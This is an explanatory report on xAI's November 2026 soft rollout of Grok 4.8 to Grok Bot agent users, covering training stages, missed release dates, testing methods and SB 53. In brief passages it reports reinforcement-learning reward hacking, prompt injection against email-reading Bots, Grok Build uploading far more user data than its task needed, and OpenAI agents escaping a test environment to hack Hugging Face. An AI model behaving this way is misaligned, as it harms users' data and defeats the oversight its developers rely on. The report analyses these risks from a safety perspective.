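# The soft rollout of Grok 4.8 to Grok Bot users in November 2026

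## What are Grok Bot and Grok 4.8?

Grok 4.8 is a large language model in development at xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that xAI would begin giving limited access to users of Grok Bot, its agent product, later that week (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). By 6 December several variants of the model were apparently in beta testing, but xAI had published no release date, price or benchmark result, according to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026), a short German item that was written with AI tools and relays the trade site TestingCatalog. The rumour of a 9 December release came from one person's reading of a pale "9" in a teaser image.

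The company has gone by three names in 2026. SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February, according to SpaceXSI's (2026) online news index. In May Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. The company made that name official five months after the purchase, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about changing SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed in a reply. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links this to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Reports about Grok 4.8 still mostly call the company xAI.

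Grok is a family of models that xAI began in November 2023, and Grok Bot is a product that uses models. A language model alone only turns input into output. Grok Bot gives the model a computer, a memory of earlier conversations and access to the user's accounts. The model behind such a product is called its backend model. A company can replace the backend model without changing the app on the user's phone, or let software pick a model for each task, which is called routing. Grok Bot and the Grok models have separate version numbers. In late November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, covered an update numbered Grok Bot 1.3.0, when the newest released model was Grok 4.7.

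### One task from start to finish

SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) lists sales prospecting among the Bot's jobs. The user messages a Bot from a phone or desktop computer, much as one would text a colleague, and asks it to find likely customers and write to them, without setting up a workflow first. The Bot works on its own cloud computer, which has a web browser and a terminal (a window for typed commands) and keeps running when the user walks away. It researches the companies, fills in missing details about them and drafts an email to each. Every email waits in the user's inbox for approval.

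To do this, the Bot signs in to the user's own accounts. Software usually connects to other software through an API, an interface that a service provides for programs. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), published at the launch, explains that a Bot can also work through ordinary web pages, so it can use services that have no good API. A user who wants to repeat a job can have the Bot follow along once. The Bot saves the steps as a "routine", takes corrections and then runs the routine by itself.

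Users can also run several Bots at once. The Bots share the cloud computer, message each other and pass work along. xAI gives an example from its own engineering team, in which one Bot reproduces a product fault, files a ticket and hands the repair to a second Bot. Some xAI employees put one Bot in charge of the rest.

How much the user gets to approve depends on the job. On SpaceXAI's list, the Bot that clears out old email and subscriptions asks before discarding anything, but the one that builds websites buys the domain and puts the site online, and the one that handles customer support makes routine refunds within the user's policy. An xAI salesperson quoted in the launch post was happy to let a Bot run a workflow "without me verifying and reviewing". These accounts come from the seller and its staff, so they are good evidence of what Grok Bot is for but poor evidence of how reliably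 it works. xAI's choice of model matters more for Grok Bot than for a chat window because the model, finished or not, can act in people's mailboxes and payment systems.

### Cursor's part, and who had access

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, helped build Grok Bot. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the two AI teams built the product together, according to 龙 in *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, an August report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Cursor had been testing Grok Bot internally since late June under the code name "Sand". Accounts differ on when the purchase went through. Axios' *Scoop*, from July, treats Cursor as already acquired, while the Wallstreetcn report says SpaceX told staff in August that the deal could close that week. The Mac version of Grok Bot downloads from Cursor's servers, and Cursor's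 help site explains the subscription plans.

xAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026, on desktop and iOS. Three subscriptions included it: SuperGrok Heavy, which is xAI's own, and Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. The Cursor plans cost $200 a month and $120 a month per seat, by the record that Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) keeps of changes to xAI's site. There was soon a free trial as well, with a usage credit and a limit of seven days, which Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026) picked up on 19 August.

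At the launch, Musk wrote that xAI would widen the beta once it had fixed the basic problems and released Grok 4.6, which was due that week. Grok 4.6 came out the next day, and on 21 August xAI extended Grok Bot to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and every Cursor Teams plan. xAI's news index also lists a post dated 26 August, with the same title as the 21 August announcement, that names the plain SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans. Enterprise customers got access on 3 September, with two weeks of free use.

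By November, access to Grok Bot had become complicated. On 12 October xAI had announced a single subscription for Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of X, in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). Its paid tiers are Plus at $8 a month, Premium at $30, Super at $100 and Ultra at $200. xAI's comparison of the tiers has no entry for Grok Bot. But Premium includes the benefits of SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, which had both included Grok Bot since August, so Premium and the tiers above it very probably include it too. It is unclear whether Plus does. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans, so two sets of plans ran side by side. Parvez (2026) called the result a "jumble" in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, an Engadget piece from two days before Musk's announcement.

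So "Bot users" could mean an individual paying about $30 a month or the entire staff of a large company. EconoTimes did not report Musk saying which plans or how many people would get Grok 4.8.

### How a model is made

On 10 November, Musk described Grok 4.8 by its place in a sequence of training stages. That sequence affects what users could expect to receive.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. If that probability was one in four, the penalty is about 1.39; if it was nine in ten, the penalty is about 0.11. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower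 the average penalty. The resulting model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it tends to continue a text rather than follow the instructions in it.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a far smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. For an agent, a good answer may be a series of actions, such as opening a page, reading a table and typing a command. The model learns to imitate these answers, so the results depend heavily on who chose the examples and how well they chose. Musk said that xAI had revised this dataset extensively for Grok 4.8.

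In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually many times, instead of copying a given answer. A grader, which may be another model or a program that checks whether code runs, scores the attempts. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This can make a model better than its training examples at long tasks like those Grok Bot does. But the model learns whatever earns a high score, which may include tricks the grader wasn't designed to catch.

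Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Each checkpoint is a complete model that anyone with the right hardware can run, and two saved a week apart may behave quite differently even if they have the same name. Running a model to produce answers is called inference. It happens whenever a user gives a Bot a job, but it also takes up much of reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. xAI's rewrite of its inference and reinforcement learning software, which Musk gave as one reason for the delay, could therefore hold up training as well as the eventual service.

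Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining on 10 November and entered reinforcement learning, where its evaluation scores were still rising. Bot users were to get access the same week. If both statements were right, the first users would almost certainly have received a mid-training checkpoint, and the model xAI eventually releases could differ from it considerably.

### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

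Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026. xAI trained it with Cursor and marketed it more for programming and agent work than for casual chat. Axios reported that it was available that day in Cursor, Grok Build (xAI's coding tool) and xAI's developer console, but not in the European Union, and that it cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. In xAI's news index, the Grok 4.5 post is dated 16 July. The 8 July date is safer because Axios covered the launch as it happened, while xAI has edited its index since then. A copy of the index from 3 November has "SpaceXSI" in entries from months before that name existed.

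Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, one day after Grok Bot. SpaceXSI says the model focuses particularly on long-running agents. Within two weeks, xAI had also made it available through GitHub, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, and xAI presented it as its most powerful model for coding and knowledge work.

Grok 4.8 is the intended successor, but few details that a customer could use are available so far. Musk has said it has 2.5 trillion parameters. In early December, xAI's release notes for developers still listed Grok 4.7 as the newest text model, Schock reported, again citing TestingCatalog. The notes did not state Grok 4.8's price, the identifier programs would use to call it, or how much text it can take in at once. Big Hat Group had found much the same on 29 November. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6. By 6 December,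 76 days had passed since Grok 4.7.

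## What did Musk promise on 10 November, and how had the schedule moved?

Musk's remarks about Grok 4.8 were online by the morning of Tuesday 10 November in the United States. The fullest account is *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026), which the Chinese technology news site 快科技 published at 21:36 in Beijing, or 8:36 a.m. in New York. EconoTimes published a shorter account the next day. Both outlets paraphrase Musk, and their wording differs in places, but they agree on five claims.

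- **Reinforcement learning had begun.** Pretraining was over.
- **Evaluation scores were rising.** Evaluations are the tests a developer runs on a model while training it. Musk gave no figures for them, as Schock pointed out, so nobody outside xAI can check this. It is also a weak claim, since scores normally rise during reinforcement learning unless something has gone wrong.
- **The model was very different from Grok 4.7.** EconoTimes has "a major departure".
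- **It was not impressive yet.** In EconoTimes' version, the model's current state did not impress Musk. In 快科技's, it had not reached the point of being stunning, which is a milder admission. 快科技 adds that Musk said xAI was now rebuilding the foundations properly, and predicted that the model would turn into something special.
- **Grok Bot users would start getting it later that week.** EconoTimes describes the access as limited, and Schock has it going to "some" users. 快科技 and Schock are no more specific than EconoTimes about who would get it.

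快科技 also reported that Musk did not expect Grok 4.8 to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He said Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5, probably in two to three months, which means between 10 January and 10 February 2027. According to Schock, Musk was answering a question when he said "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, so the comparison was probably a separate reply and not part of the main post.

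Musk's admission that his next model was unimpressive is more believable than most of what he says before a launch, because sellers rarely volunteer such things. 快科技 wrote that Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had all started strong and then disappointed, and that Musk was now lowering expectations. Musk had said earlier that xAI would never tune Grok for benchmarks, which he considers cheating, and 快科技 suggested that this could serve as an excuse for poor scores. Musk may have thought the model was weak and also seen an advantage in saying so early.

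Schock found that almost everything known about Grok 4.8 came from Musk, and neither EconoTimes nor 快科技 cites a separate statement from xAI. Musk runs the company, so his posts are better evidence of its plans than a leak would be, but they commit xAI to much less than a published release date would.

### The extra one to two weeks

Schock also reports a promise that xAI would spend another one to two weeks refining the model after the soft rollout. He cites TestingCatalog for this and dates it to mid-November.

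It is unclear whether Musk said this in the 10 November post. EconoTimes and 快科技 both leave it out, even though much of 快科技's article is about how late the model was. But Schock presents the rollout and the refinement together, as if they came from one statement, and "mid-November" could be a loose way of dating the 10th. A follow-up reply later that day or week would fit all three accounts.

The deadlines are the same either way, because the refinement was to follow the rollout. Musk said "later this week" on a Tuesday, which means a rollout between Wednesday 11 and Sunday 15 November. One to two weeks of refinement would then end between 18 and 29 November. Schock doesn't report Musk saying what would happen after that, though a general release is the natural guess. On 6 December Schock wrote that the original window had passed.

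### The September schedule

Musk had said earlier, on 14 September, that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a report from the Chinese site IT之家 (IT Home). "Training" here must mean pretraining, since reinforcement learning was still to come.

14 September was a Monday, so the week ended on the 20th. Musk reported the same step as done on 10 November, 57 days after the September post and 51 days after the end of that week, a slip of roughly seven to eight weeks. The true slip may be smaller, because Musk also said that reinforcement learning was under way, and neither outlet reports when it began.

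The reasons he gave for the delay were the software rewrite and the revised fine-tuning data, though 快科技 mentions only the rewrite.

Musk had already said in the September post that xAI was training Grok 4.8 with an all-new C++ software stack, so the rewrite can't have been a complete surprise. He still expected at that point to start reinforcement learning within days. Presumably the later parts of the software took longer than he had allowed for.

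Both reasons also concern work that comes after pretraining. So pretraining may have ended roughly on time in September, and xAI may not have been ready for the next step until weeks later. This is conjecture, since neither outlet reports when pretraining ended, but it fits the reasons Musk gave better than a slow pretraining run would.

According to Schock, Musk said in early October, between the two schedules, that most requests to Grok Bot were simple and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 answered them, or would answer them. Schock's German can be read both ways. If the variant was already answering requests, some version of Grok 4.8 was working inside the product a month before the promised soft rollout. The other reading, that Musk was describing a plan, fits better with what he said in November.

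快科技 counted the delay from a different date, writing that Grok 4.8 should normally have come out at the end of October and was already more than half a month late. It didn't attribute that date to Musk and may have extrapolated it from the earlier gaps between releases, which were 35 and 40 days. Adding those gaps to 21 September gives 26 and 31 October.

Musk's expectations for the model changed less than its schedule. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that in mid-September he said Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 might reach the level of OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, the strongest models of those two companies, and Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. His concession in November that Grok 4.8 would not match Opus 5.5 was consistent with that forecast. 快科技's account of the November remarks mentions Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 but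 not Grok 4.9.

### Musk's earlier dates

Musk made his broadest promise of the year on 28 June. He said that new models "completely trained from scratch" would come out every month for the rest of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

xAI released a main Grok model in each of the next three months, and then none in October or November. Not all three were new from scratch, either. Grok 4.5, in July, used a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. For Grok 4.6, in August, xAI kept that size and improved the later training stages, as Musk himself explained in a post that Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, quotes. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) likewise has xAI's engineers spending more time on training the previous model. Grok 4.7, in September,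 had a larger base model of 2.1 trillion parameters. That makes two new base models in five months, where the promise implied five. Counting xAI's voice models and other side products would raise the number of releases, but Musk made the promise while announcing a main Grok model, so the stricter count seems fair.

His dates for particular models did better.

| Model | When Musk gave the date | Date he gave | Actual release | Result |
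| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | By 8 July | 9 July | 8 July | One day early |
| Grok 4.6 | By 28 July | Around 7 August | 12 August | Five days late |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 August | That week | 12 August | On time |
| Grok 4.7 | By 28 July | "A few weeks" after Grok 4.6 | 21 September | 40 days after Grok 4.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | Before 12 September | 12 September | 21 September | Nine days late |

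PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), published on the morning of the launch, gives the 9 July date. IT之家's 14 September report gives the original date for Grok 4.7 and Musk's warning that the model needed a few more days because of a possible fault in its reinforcement learning. BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* reports that xAI released it the following Monday.

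Grok 4.5 had missed an earlier date, which the table leaves out because it is unclear who set it. In late May Musk announced that the base model, then called V9-Medium, had finished training. According to the copy of his post on the website Backlist, he wrote that fine-tuning was under way and that "reinforcement learning begins in a few days". Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* gave the public release as "within weeks". Free Press Journal mentions later updates that pointed to mid-June, but doesn't say whether they were Musk's. The model came out on 8 July, about three weeks after mid-June.

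The version numbers also changed. On 18 July Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.6, would have 2 trillion parameters and would finish its initial training the following week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). Ten days later, Grok 4.6 was the name of the 1.5-trillion-parameter model, and the larger one had become Grok 4.7. A model called Grok 4.6 came out in August, but the one Musk had described in mid-July almost certainly came out in September. Grok 4.8 could likewise be a different model from the one Musk described on 10 November.

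### What the record can predict

Musk was right both times he announced a release a day or two ahead, when the model was evidently ready. When he gave more notice he ran late, once by five days and once by nine. That is very little data, all from one summer, but it gives some reason to expect that a rollout promised for "later this week" would happen roughly on time. A soft rollout is also easier to deliver than a release, because xAI needed no price, documentation or finished model and could choose how many people got access. A few dozen users would have been enough to keep the promise as EconoTimes reported it.

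The main evidence against this is the September schedule for Grok 4.8, another "this week" promise, which Musk apparently missed by up to eight weeks. The difference may be that in September he was predicting when engineers would finish a piece of work, while in July and August he was saying when xAI would release a model it already had. The November rollout looks more like the July and August cases, provided xAI had a usable checkpoint and the new inference software worked well enough to serve it.

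Like the September promise, the estimate of one to two weeks for refinement depends on how training goes. It is also hard to check, because Musk is not reported to have said what the refined model had to achieve. xAI could therefore declare the work finished, or extend it, and outsiders would have no basis for objecting.

The earlier models give a rough estimate of the timing of a general release. V9-Medium was released as Grok 4.5 about six weeks after its main training ended in late May. The larger model that became Grok 4.7 took eight or nine weeks, if it finished its initial training in late July as Musk expected. Counting the same intervals from 10 November gives a date between about 22 December and 12 January. A release at the end of the refinement, on 29 November at the latest, would have come within 19 days of Musk's post, much faster than either predecessor. But if pretraining had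 already ended in September, the comparison doesn't hold, because xAI could have done much of the later work before Musk's post.

Musk's dates for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 show how long xAI took to ship those models but don't indicate their quality.

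## What can a soft rollout test, and how had xAI tested earlier models?

xAI could learn a good deal about Grok 4.8's quality without giving the model to anyone. A fixed test, or benchmark, is a list of tasks with a way of scoring the results. A developer can run each new checkpoint through the same list and see whether the score has gone up. The rising evaluation scores that Musk mentioned presumably came from tests of this kind. The weakness of a benchmark is that somebody chose its tasks in advance and set up a tidy computer for the model to do them on.

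Customers make vague requests, change their minds halfway through a job and keep fifteen years of mail in one inbox. Websites log their Bots out, move a button or load so slowly that the model clicks on the wrong thing. A soft rollout exposes the model to these conditions and shows the developer how long real jobs take and what they cost to run. xAI clearly cares about both. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), published eight days before Musk's remarks, advertised Bots that were faster, more reliable in the browser and used fewer resources. A new backend model could beat the old one on every benchmark and still undo those gains, for instance by taking forty steps to do a job that used to take fifteen.

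Benchmarks also miss some failures because nobody thought to measure them. In July 2026 someone testing Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, found that it had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded until then. A test that checked only whether the code ran could have missed the excess upload.

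### Who gets the model, and what they know

In a staff-only beta, the developer gives the model to its own employees, who can complain directly to the engineers. If the model ruins their work, the company bears the loss. A disclosed beta goes to outsiders who know they are using something unfinished, as Grok Bot's first customers did in August. These users can be careful with it, but their expectations of a new model will affect what they report.

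A silent rollout avoids that bias. The developer switches some customers to the new model without telling them, so they behave as usual and have no reason to take extra care.

The fourth method is a public comparison arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A developer can enter an unreleased model under a code name, so its brand doesn't affect the votes. But visitors judge single replies, and a good reply is weak evidence that a model can clear an inbox.

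The rollout Musk announced for Grok 4.8 falls somewhere between a disclosed beta and a silent rollout. Anyone who followed him knew it was coming, but customers couldn't know from the announcement whether xAI had switched their own Bot to the new model.

### Grok 4.1 on live traffic

xAI's best-documented precedent is a silent one. From 1 to 14 November 2025 it sent a growing share of the traffic on grok.com, X and its mobile apps to preliminary builds of Grok 4.1, as xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) recounts. Throughout those two weeks it ran blind pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The judges preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous production model 64.78% of the time. xAI announced the model's release on 17 November, three days after the rollout ended.

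The launch post doesn't give the number of comparisons or the share of traffic. Even with only 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the improvement would still be real. Justifying the figure's two decimal places would take tens of millions of comparisons. xAI also tested several "builds", so the figure may not describe the exact model it released.

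It is harder to know why the judges preferred Grok 4.1. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* interprets the result as users finding the model "more useful, accurate, or engaging". A preference vote can't show which of those qualities led to the choice, and xAI had trained Grok 4.1 for style and personality, among other things. The post doesn't specify that the judges were users, though that is the natural reading.

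xAI checked accuracy separately, and its method is perhaps the more useful precedent. It took a sample of real questions from its production traffic, broke the new model's answers into individual claims and calculated the share of claims that contained errors. It reported a significant fall in that share. Here the live traffic supplied realistic test questions, and nobody's liking for a warm tone could affect the score, at least in principle.

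xAI also used anonymous entries for the same model. In the text section of LMArena, a public comparison site, the version that reasons before answering had the code name "quasarflux" and the faster version was "tensor". They took first and second place, with ratings of 1483 and 1465. The leading version was 31 points ahead of the best model from another company.

These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of *d* points implies an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 31-point lead implies a win rate of about 54%. By the same formula, the 64.78% win rate from the silent rollout corresponds to a lead of about 106 points. The two tests had different judges and questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Grok 4.1 was clearly better liked than its predecessor and only slightly more than its nearest rival.

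This design would be difficult to repeat with Grok Bot. A chatbot can write two answers to one question using only a little more computing time, but an agent that does the same job twice in a real account may send two emails or issue two refunds. xAI could run the second model in a copy of the account, but that would be a simulated environment again. Otherwise it has to give the two models different jobs and compare the averages, which takes more data because some jobs are harder than others. If Grok 4.7 completed 80% of jobs and Grok 4.8 completed 84%, xAI would need more than 1,400 jobs on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

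### Grok 4.5 at SpaceX and Tesla

On 28 June 2026 Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla. In his post, quoted in IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), he wrote that early evaluations put the model "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", Anthropic's model. He added that reinforcement learning was still improving it, so the testers had an unfinished checkpoint, as Grok Bot users would if he kept his November promise. He didn't say in the post how many testers there were or what they were testing.

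The public release followed ten days later. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) put the model on par with Claude Opus 4.8, which fits Musk's description. But the article was published on launch day, so it can hardly be based on much independent testing.

Engineers were a sensible first audience for a model aimed at programmers, but they had other tools to choose from. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) had reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that some xAI staff used Claude for coding. People who know the rival tools make good critics. But they may also use a weaker tool only for easy jobs, and some may hesitate to tell Elon Musk that his model is bad.

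The case for outside testers is stronger for Grok Bot because its customers do so many kinds of work. xAI's employees cover some of that range. The launch post, excerpted in Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026), describes one Bot at the company that finds desks for new hires and processes invoices from Gmail, and another that updates customer records from call transcripts. xAI may have tried Grok 4.8 on those Bots first. But a few departments of one company use a small set of programs in similar ways, so testing there would miss many of the oddities in other people's accounts.

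### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person, once in every 1,000 tasks. If each task carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 tasks this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, and for 3,000 tasks it is about 95%.

That calculation assumes that users notice and report the mistake every time. But they may not find out that the Bot sent the file, or may not bother to report it. The right-hand column shows the chance that xAI hears of the mistake if users report only one occurrence in ten.

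| Tasks in the rollout | Chance the mistake happens at least once | Chance xAI hears of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

For example, 50 users who each gave their Bot five tasks a day would produce 1,750 tasks in a week. The mistake would have an 83% chance of happening that week, but only about a 16% chance of reaching xAI. If xAI then released the model to enough people for a million tasks a day, the mistake would happen about a thousand times a day.

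The independence assumption is also optimistic, because failures tend to cluster around particular programs, languages or habits. If none of the 50 users keeps accounts in an obscure bookkeeping program, their tasks won't show how the model behaves in it, however many they run. A varied group of testers can therefore be more useful than a group that runs more tasks.

Testing is also harder because xAI planned to change the model during the rollout. A thousand tasks completed without a fault on one checkpoint are some evidence about the next, but further training can introduce new faults as well as remove old ones. Strictly, xAI would have to restart the count with each new version.

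### An unfinished model in someone's account

A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only after the user does something, such as believing the answer or copying the code. Grok Bot's mistakes can cause harm without the user doing anything. They can also reach other people, who never agreed to test anything, and some can't be undone. For example, a user can't recall an email that a customer has read.

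A mid-training checkpoint may also lack some of the training that makes a model safe. In its safety framework, which took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) attributes much of its models' tendency to refuse malicious requests to post-training, the stages after pretraining. Grok 4.8 had not yet finished post-training. The framework also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A Bot that reads email from strangers is an obvious target, and a checkpoint could do ordinary jobs well and still be easy to fool this way.

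Approvals help most just before an action that is hard to reverse, mainly sending a message, paying someone, or deleting or publishing something. In xAI's own list of jobs, some Bots wait for approval at those points and others don't. Approvals do much less to control what a Bot reads. In the Grok Build case, the upload itself was the harm, and approving the finished code would not have prevented it. To prevent that kind of harm, the user has to limit which accounts and files the Bot can open.

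It also matters whether the model or the surrounding software decides when a user must approve an action. With Grok Bot 1.0, SpaceXSI introduced Bots that identify unfinished work, offer to do it and involve people "when a decision requires their judgment". If the software holds every outgoing email until the user clicks a button, the safeguard works however bad the model is. But if the model itself chooses which decisions need a human, xAI is testing the safeguard too, and a weak checkpoint may fail to ask when it should.

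Tsai doesn't trust xAI with his own data but expects that most people "will throw caution to the wind in order to get results". A user who has approved forty good drafts probably won't read the next one very closely.

### What xAI's own framework requires

Under the June framework, xAI evaluates its models for serious risks before their "wider deployment", and must complete these evaluations before releasing a model for public use. A soft rollout to a few customers might come before "wider deployment", so xAI could finish the evaluations afterwards. But xAI also applies its risk process "as appropriate" to checkpoints, and commits to proceeding with the "use of the model" only if it judges the risks acceptable. This last commitment is broad enough to cover a soft rollout, but it is a weak test because xAI makes the judgement itself and the sections on risk contain no numerical limits.

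The framework allows xAI to limit a model's full functionality to trusted parties to reduce risk. A limited release can therefore be a safety measure, provided that xAI chooses the recipients for that reason and not simply because they pay for Grok Bot.

The framework's four main risk areas are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A Bot that deletes the wrong folder is unlikely to fall under any of these, so the framework offers Grok Bot users little protection from the mistakes they are most likely to encounter.

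### SB 53 and the meaning of "deploy"

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some of these promises legally binding. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* explains that large developers must keep the commitments in their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. This could matter for xAI in particular. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* says the company breached its August 2025 safety policy almost immediately, when it released Grok Code Fast 1. California had not yet enacted SB 53 at the time.

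SB 53 was almost certainly still in force in November 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), dated 22 October, treats it as enacted law alongside similar laws in New York and Illinois. The key takeaways in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) mention new rules on AI audits but no repeal of SB 53. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a federal bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development, but the bill was a draft in June. xAI is suing California over a different law, on disclosing training data, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the district court refused to block that law.

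The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If Grok 4.8 uses all of its 2.5 trillion parameters for every token, it would pass that threshold after about 6.7 trillion tokens, which is not a lot for a model of this size. If it uses only a tenth of them for each token, as some large models do, it would need 67 trillion. So the act probably applies, though outsiders can't be sure. xAI has behaved as if its models were covered. In its previous framework, dated 31 December, xAI (2025) declared that the document complied with the act. The June edition doesn't name the act, but that doesn't change xAI's duties under it.

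A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. A model card containing this information is enough.

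All of this depends on how the act defines "deploy". It means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified definitions has the same wording.

The soft rollout of Grok 4.8 was arguably an evaluation, since access was to be limited, training was still under way, and xAI planned to refine the model afterwards. On this view, the transparency report isn't due until the general release.

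The other reading is that xAI would be deploying the model. Grok Bot's users are mostly paying customers who want their invoices processed, and they didn't sign up to evaluate a model. The act also doesn't specify whose purpose counts. If the developer's hope of learning something were enough, the exception would cover almost any launch, since every developer monitors a new model.

Whether the exception applies probably depends on the details of the rollout. A test with a small group of volunteers who knew they had a test model and sent in feedback would fit the exception well. Quietly making Grok 4.8 the backend model for a growing share of customers, as xAI did with Grok 4.1 before the act took effect, looks much more like deployment, even if xAI measured the results carefully. The reports of Musk's remarks don't make clear which of these he meant. If xAI went ahead without a transparency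 report, it may have broken the law, depending on how the law is interpreted.

A staff-only beta is simpler, because a company's own employees are not a third party. For internal use, a large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months. Developers submit these summaries confidentially, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the public wouldn't see what xAI had concluded about a model its staff were testing. The Grok 4.5 case is slightly more complicated because Tesla is a separate company from SpaceX, but the exception for evaluation would probably have covered Tesla's employees.

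SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and California found that even this did not qualify (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the act (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If an early version of Grok 4.8 emptied a customer's inbox or paid the wrong supplier, xAI would almost certainly not have to report it under SB 53.

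## Did the soft rollout happen, and where did it stand on 6 December?

Some Grok Bot users had probably received Grok 4.8 by the end of November, but no report cites confirmation from xAI, and the start date is unknown. During the promised week, xAI launched Grok Bot 1.0 and updated its developer changelog. *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, dates the launch to the early hours of 12 November in Beijing, when it was still 11 November in New York. The changelog update came two days later, and Grok 4.7 was still the newest text model in SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026).

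| Date | Event | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Launch of Grok Bot 1.0 | Confirmed by xAI; date from 钛媒体 |
| 11–15 November | Limited access to Grok 4.8 due to begin | Stated by Musk beforehand; start unconfirmed |
| 13 November | Developer release notes updated without Grok 4.8 | Confirmed by xAI |
| 18–29 November | Refinement of Grok 4.8 due to end | Inferred from Musk's remarks |
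| By 29 November | Several Grok 4.8 variants in testing through Grok Bot | Reported second-hand by Big Hat Group |
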